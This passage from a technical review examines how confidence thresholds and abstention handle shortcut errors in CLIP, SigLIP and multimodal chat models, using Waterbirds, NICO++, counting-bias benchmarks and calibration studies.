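The confidence thresholds let many errors through. When OpenAI's CLIP answered for every test image, it was wrong on 15.5% of them, or about 900. Its threshold withheld about half of those errors and 14% of the correct answers. SigLIP made far fewer errors without a threshold, and its threshold withheld about 80% of them and 15% of the correct answers.

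For OpenAI's CLIP, 28.1% of the answers given in the worst group were wrong, compared with 22.7% under the group-agnostic reference. These figures imply that the group's error rate before abstention was about 33%. The threshold lowered that rate, but only about half as much as it would have if it had worked equally well for every group. If this was also the least-covered group, the threshold withheld roughly 28% of its correct answers and 43% of its errors, and the remaining errors were confident enough to pass.

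The margin's worst-group risk was clearly above the reference in five of the six combinations of model and prompts. These CLIP and SigLIP models' confidence is therefore usually less useful for finding errors in the worst group than in other groups, as it was in the smaller networks.

### Species prompts and class-name prompts

Whether abstention helped the worst group depended on the prompt. The table shows worst-group selective risk with the margin at three target coverages.

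| Model and prompts | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP, species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP, class names | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP, class names | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP, class names | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

Stricter thresholds lowered the worst group's error rate with species prompts, where fewer than half of its answers were wrong, but raised it with class-name prompts, where more than half were wrong. All six rows match the theorem that Jones and colleagues proved for symmetric margins, although this doesn't show that the margins here were symmetric.

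Overall selective risk fell in all six cases. For LAION CLIP with class-name prompts, it fell from 37.2% to 34.7% as target coverage dropped from 90% to 70%, but worst-group risk rose by more than 5 points. An evaluator who saw only the overall figures would conclude that abstaining more had made the model safer.

### Changing the background behind the same bird

The margin could be larger on matched images for reasons other than the background, such as birds that are easier to recognize. To check, Sahoo and colleagues pasted each of the 5,794 test birds onto four backgrounds, keeping its position and size fixed. They measured how much the margin changed when they replaced land with water or the reverse. Because any new background can change the logits, they compared this with the change from replacing one scene with another of the same type.

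With species prompts, changing the type of background moved the margin farther than changing the scene within a type, by a factor of 1.67 for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 for LAION CLIP and 1.39 for SigLIP. The researchers had required the lower end of the ratio's 95% interval to exceed 1.5, and of the six combinations of model and prompts, only SigLIP with species prompts fell short. Changing the type of background moved the average of the two highest logits only 1.04 to 1.09 times as far as changing the scene within a type. The background mainly affects how far one class leads the other, rather than how well the image matches the prompts overall.

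As expected, moving mismatched birds to their usual type of background also raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and moving matched birds to the other type lowered it in all 12. The composites may contain visible editing flaws, and two water scenes can differ in ways other than the water, so the ratios don't measure the background's effect exactly. They are still good evidence that the background changes zero-shot confidence as well as the predicted label.

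### Maximum logit and random noise

If the difference between logits depends so strongly on the background, a score that relies less on that difference should treat groups more evenly. One such score is the maximum logit, which equals the average of the top two logits plus half their difference. For example, an image with top logits of 27 and 24 has a larger margin than one with 29 and 28 (3 compared with 1), but the second image has the higher maximum logit, so the model would answer it first under that score.

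Thresholding on the maximum logit reduced the Waterbirds coverage gaps to between 4 and 6 points with species prompts, but overall selective risk rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, and worst-group risk at 80% coverage did not clearly change. The models answered more minority images, but their answers on those images were about as likely to be wrong as before.

More even coverage doesn't necessarily make a confidence score better, since thresholding random numbers would also cover every group equally often. To check for this, Sahoo and colleagues replaced part of each image's margin rank with a random number, repeating this 20 times for each proportion of noise. They consider a score no better than noise if some mixture matches or beats it on both coverage gap and overall risk, and beats it on at least one. On Waterbirds, maximum logit passed this test for all three models. With species prompts, its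 overall risk was 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than that of a noisy margin with the same coverage gap.

Another alternative, averaging the margin over each image and four flipped or cropped copies, improved accuracy more. It lowered OpenAI CLIP's worst-group risk from 28.1% to 22.8% and its overall risk from 9.8% to 7.6%, and left the coverage gap almost unchanged. The other two models also improved with species prompts, but with class-name prompts SigLIP's worst-group risk rose from 52.3% to 54.4%. The method also requires four extra passes through the image encoder.

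### The opposite result on NICO++

The advantage of maximum logit disappeared on NICO++, a collection of photographs in 60 categories. Its groups are six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. At 80% target coverage, the margin's coverage gap was only 6 to 10 points. Using maximum logit instead changed the gap by +0.3 points for OpenAI's CLIP, −2.6 for LAION CLIP and −4.3 for SigLIP. It also raised selective risk by 5.4 to 6.6 points in the worst context and by about 4 points overall. For OpenAI's CLIP, it did no better than adding noise to the margin.

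The margin worked well on NICO++. Lowering OpenAI CLIP's target coverage from 90% to 70% reduced risk in the worst context from 18.0% to 6.6%, and there was no clear evidence that the worst context did worse than the group-agnostic reference. But each NICO++ group contains all the images in a context, whether or not the object usually appears there, so a boat and a car photographed on water belong to the same group. Shortcut errors would be concentrated in unusual combinations of object and context, so this result doesn't show that the margin filters them out.

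### Larger encoders

Sahoo and colleagues repeated the audit with ViT-L/14 versions of both CLIP models, which differ from the earlier versions in both patch size and encoder size. The table gives accuracy without abstention and the margin's coverage gap at 80% target coverage.

| Model and test | Accuracy, ViT-B/32 | Accuracy, ViT-L/14 | Gap, ViT-B/32 (points) | Gap, ViT-L/14 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
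| OpenAI CLIP, Waterbirds, species | 84.5% | 95.0% | 13.3 | 31.8 |
| LAION CLIP, Waterbirds, species | 86.7% | 93.4% | 22.0 | 9.1 |
| OpenAI CLIP, Waterbirds, class names | 70.6% | 83.9% | 9.2 | 26.8 |
| LAION CLIP, Waterbirds, class names | 61.6% | 74.2% | 4.9 | 13.8 |
| OpenAI CLIP, NICO++ | 83.3% | 90.4% | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| LAION CLIP, NICO++ | 85.2% | 90.6% | 7.3 | 8.6 |

The larger encoders were more accurate in every case, but the coverage gap did not change consistently. With species prompts on Waterbirds, the gap more than doubled for OpenAI's CLIP and fell by more than half for LAION CLIP.

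The larger gap for OpenAI's CLIP could mean that the bigger model is more cautious about mismatched birds, but many of the answers withheld were correct. At 95.0% accuracy, the model makes only about 290 errors on the test set. If overall coverage was close to its target, the threshold withheld about 52% of the least-covered group. That is about 330 images if the group is one of the two with 642 images, or about 1,170 if it is one of the two with 2,255. Either way, the threshold withheld more images from that group than the model got wrong in all four groups together.

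Maximum logit was a worse choice for this encoder than for the smaller version. Compared with the margin, it narrowed the gap by 19 points but clearly raised worst-group risk, by 7.4 points, whereas the smaller version showed no clear change in that risk. Sahoo and colleagues report this difference between the two scores but not the margin's own worst-group risk for the larger encoders, so their results don't show whether a larger model's remaining minority-group errors pass the threshold more or less often.

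### Thresholds tuned on a different mix of groups

A threshold also depends on the images used to set it. In the Waterbirds audit, those images had the same balance of backgrounds as the test set. A developer may instead have only images that resemble the training set, in which 95% of birds appear on their usual background.

In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) measured abstention on both mixes with the same fine-tuned ResNet-50. For each column below, they set the threshold and measured the results on the same mix.

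| | Training mix | Test mix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 96.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy on the most confident 90% of images | 99.1% | 88.2% |
| Coverage at 95% accuracy | 100% | 60.9% |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 90.1% | 27.5% |

Suppose a developer wants 95% accuracy and tunes the threshold on the training mix. The network already exceeds the target there, so the developer lets it answer everything. Its accuracy on the test mix is then 84.3%. To reach 95% on the test mix, the network would have to abstain on 39% of the images.

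The same problem affects stricter thresholds. Suppose that at a given threshold, a model answers 95% of matched images and gets 0.5% of those answers wrong, and answers 70% of mismatched images and gets 25% of those wrong. When 5% of images are mismatched, overall selective risk is 1.4%. When half are mismatched, it is 10.9%, although the model, the threshold and the results within each group are unchanged.

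If a developer tunes the threshold for coverage, so that the model answers 80% of the training mix, the model will probably answer fewer than 80% of a balanced set, because matched birds tend to have larger margins. The developer would notice the extra abstentions, whereas a threshold tuned for accuracy can fail without any visible sign.

Statistical guarantees don't remove this risk. Gogulapati chose thresholds using an upper confidence bound on the error rate, to account for the limited number of labelled images. The bound is valid only if future images come from the same population as those used to set the threshold, and a change in the mix of groups violates that condition.

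Choi and colleagues tried to make confidence more reliable. Their method continues training on images that the network got right, while pushing its confidence towards the minimum on held-out images that it got wrong. The held-out set had the same mix as the training set, so it contained only 120 mismatched birds. On the test mix, coverage at 95% accuracy rose from 60.9% to 66.5%. An existing method, self-adaptive training, reached 70.0%. Both results cover all groups together, so the worst group may not have benefited.

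Developers who have group labels can instead find a safe threshold for each group and apply the strictest one to every image. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tested this method on signals rather than photographs. The strictest threshold restored control of the error rate when the mix of groups changed, but the share of inputs that the classifier could answer with a guarantee fell from 62% to 2% at a target error rate of 10%, and from 90% to 28% at a target of 20%. The hardest group determines the threshold, and each group had only 200 examples for setting it. The method would be harder still to apply to Waterbirds. With 56 held-out waterbirds on land, as many as in the training set, even zero errors would not be enough to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate in that group was below 5%.

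## Testing multimodal chat models

A multimodal chat model, such as GPT-5 or Qwen3-VL, takes images and text and answers in text. These models include the largest pretrained systems, so if scale lowers the confidence of shortcut errors, the effect might appear in them. But a chat model has no fixed list of classes, so an evaluator first has to decide what counts as its confidence.

### Three ways to measure confidence

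A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability, called a softmax score, for every token in its vocabulary. An evaluator who can read these scores can measure the model's confidence using the probability of the answer's tokens or the entropy of the scores, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Evaluators can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning.

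None of these is equivalent to a classifier's softmax score. Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "duck" and 0.4 to "waterbird", its top score is only 0.5, although both answers may be right. Token probabilities also depend on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits just as temperature scaling does. A gap of 2 logits between two options gives a confidence of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, but almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 0.1.

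*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared training-free uncertainty measures on twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. On short answers, the entropy of the least certain token had an AUROC of 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.75 at a temperature of 1. On two multiple-choice tests, ten repeated answers had on average only 1.4 and 2.3 distinct meanings, so agreement between answers was equally high for many right and wrong answers.

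Stated percentages were among the weakest measures. The models stated the maximum confidence in 80.7% of the answers with a readable figure, whether they were right or wrong, and larger models did not solve this. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence also depends little on the reasoning behind the answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that, in a test on degraded images, token probability had an AUROC of up to 0.99, while the same model's stated confidence did no better than chance.

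The effect of model size also depends on how confidence is measured. Seifi and colleagues showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. The average AUROC of this method rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest. For the best method based on repeated answers, it stayed between 0.73 and 0.75.

Even the best measures missed many errors. If at most 20% of the answers are allowed to be wrong, a perfect ranking would let the models answer 78% of the short questions, but the best single method let them answer only 51%. Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to confident wrong answers, but they did not separate shortcut errors from other errors.

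### Shortcut errors on photographs

The early chat model MiniGPT-4 did only slightly better on CounterAnimal's easy photographs than on its hard ones, mainly because it did badly on both. Later benchmarks test chat models for shortcuts more directly.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test from shortcuts they had not chosen in advance. They started with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o suggested a spurious cause for 1,717 of these errors, and human reviewers accepted 194 of its suggestions. For example, the model answers "rainy" when a person is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visible.

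For each case, the team generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three chat models was 30 or more points less accurate when the feature was present. With only ten images in each set, chance could have produced some of these gaps.

The table compares error rates on the generated images that contain the misleading feature with error rates on ordinary questions from the same sources. Random guessing would give an error rate of 59.3%.

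| Model | Errors on ordinary questions | Errors on images with a misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 27.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 26.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 21.8% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 20.2% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 53.0% |
| o3 | 14.5% | 50.0% |

The larger Llama model made fewer errors on ordinary questions but more on images with a misleading feature. Size made almost no difference for Qwen, while GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4o mini. The two columns use different questions, so the misleading feature may not explain the whole gap between them. The selection also disadvantages GPT-4o and models with similar weaknesses.

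Warning the models about misleading features helped, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on these images from 42.9% to 58.1% in a separate run. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### Counting the parts of altered objects

A model that recognises a dog can answer "four legs" without counting. This shortcut works on nearly every photograph of a dog, but fails if someone edits the picture to add a leg. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered animals, logos, flags, game boards and other patterns. The models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones, average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of answers were those that would be correct for the unaltered version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was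 2.1%.

Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy to 38.1% and lowered the share of usual answers to 35.1%. A simple classifier trained on image encoders' outputs counted legs with 95.3% accuracy, so the encoders did not seem to be the main obstacle. Similarly, a new last layer can recover information about the bird in Waterbirds.

Newer models score higher on a similar test. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tests 16 models on 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count, so most of these errors were not random miscounts.

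Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 96.9% on normal images and 47.5% on altered ones. A smaller open model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 64.6% on the altered images. Both altered-image scores are far above the 17% from 2025, but the two tests use different images and question formats. Alzahrani and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in the main test. Turning it on for four models raised accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points.

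How often a model gives the usual answer also depends on the kind of image. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave that answer on 84.5% of altered images in counting questions, but only 14.5% in questions about industrial images.

Studies conflict on the effect of model size. In CounterCount, larger models usually counted better than smaller ones in the same family and gave the usual count less often, except in the Gemma-3 family. But Vo and colleagues found that larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models gave the usual answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones.

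None of these counting studies measured confidence. Vo and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, and average accuracy varied by less than a percentage point. This is only weak evidence that the errors are stable, because individual answers can change while the average stays constant. CounterCount's multiple-choice questions require a one-word answer, so an evaluator could compare the probability that models of different sizes assign to the usual count, using images on which they all choose it.

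### A planted correlation in text

Text-only language models provide more direct evidence on confidence. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut in training data and varied its strength. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including birth city, university and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the associated attribute. Otherwise, they drew the attribute at random.

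The researchers trained models on 50 differently worded descriptions of each of 10,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about 5,000 of them. They tried to detect false answers using token probabilities, entropy, attention patterns and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Some of these detectors worked well when ρ was zero, but most failed when it was 0.9. The same happened when they added information about these people to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

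If surnames determine birth cities for 90% of people, a model that predicts birth city from surname will be right about most people it has never read about. An unfamiliar person's name doesn't show whether that person is an exception, so the model has no basis for lower confidence when it is wrong.

The researchers also trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Stronger correlations made the models give this answer less often and recall fewer facts about people in their training data. Larger models had both problems too. But even the largest is tiny by current standards, and the comparison did not measure how confident the models were in their errors.

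Wang, Dong and colleagues tested deployed models, including GPT-5, on factual questions. They estimated the strength of the association between each question and the model's answer from how often the things named in the two appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the association was stronger, the models stated higher confidence and their answers agreed more across ten attempts. In two open models, the detectors also became less accurate as the association grew, and most were barely better than guessing where it was strongest. Co-occurrence is a rough proxy, though, because correct answers also tend to appear in the same articles as the subjects of their questions.

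Their theoretical explanation uses a simplified task with labels of +1 and −1. In one region of possible inputs, a shortcut predicts the label 99% of the time. Elsewhere, the label is random. The expected label in the part of the shortcut region where +1 is usual is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

It is −0.98 where −1 is usual and zero in the random region. The model's confidence is the absolute value of its output.

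The theorem concerns kernel regression, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to the training examples. Under certain conditions, its outputs on new inputs approach these expected values as the training set grows, even if it fits every training example exactly. A threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts predictions about unfamiliar inputs in the shortcut region, including the 1% that are wrong. A model that only memorised its training examples would avoid this but could not generalise.

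This theorem concerns well-calibrated confidence, as in the earlier example of blurred photographs taken on land. But a clear photograph of a waterbird on land shows the bird, so the theorem doesn't prove that a better image model must remain confident in its shortcut errors.

### Separating shortcuts from general overconfidence

Chat models can be overconfident without any shortcut. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on text questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. Shortcut tests are hard by design, so an evaluator would need to compare them with equally hard questions that have no shortcut to show that a shortcut raises confidence.

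Stated confidence is often less reliable when images are involved. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) tested two Qwen3-VL models on 13 benchmarks, many of them mathematical. The 4-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 51.6% and an ECE of 0.421. The 8-billion-parameter model had 61.0% and 0.401, so it made about a fifth fewer errors but was barely better calibrated.

They then trained the models to state separate confidences for what they saw and how they reasoned, which lowered the ECE to 0.098 and 0.071. In a manual review of 1,000 answers, they sorted the wrong answers with a combined confidence above 0.4 by cause. The most common cause was misreading the image, and less often, prior expectations overrode what the image showed. Confident shortcut errors therefore occur in such models, but they were not the main kind of confident error on these benchmarks.

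Models with similar error rates can differ greatly in calibration. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models to interpret 856 chest X-rays and state their confidence. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash made errors in 71.1% and 71.2% of answers, but their expected calibration errors were 0.411 and 0.113. Overall, the six models invented common findings most often and missed rare findings most often, as we would expect if they used frequency as a shortcut. The study doesn't report confidence separately for those errors.

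A single confidence score can't identify the source of an error. *HalluPrism* (2026) describes replacing the image with a blank canvas as one possible check. If the model still answers "yes" with high confidence, it may be relying on the question alone. Such diagnoses are not yet reliable. When the researchers altered the language input, the corresponding measure responded as intended in only 2 of 16 settings.

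*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), a small text study, measured how confident recent models were when given a misleading cue. The models matched three short handwritten exam answers, supplied as text, to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, so judging age by style led to the wrong match. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

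| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

As with Waterbirds, these averages set a lower limit on the average confidence of the errors. Even if DeepSeek V4 had stated 100% for every correct match, its wrong matches would have averaged at least about 84%. For GPT-4o, the limit is about 81%. Claude Fable 5 made few errors and was less confident on average, but the models differ in much more than size. Within five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. The study used only three texts on one topic, so it can't establish how common confident errors are.
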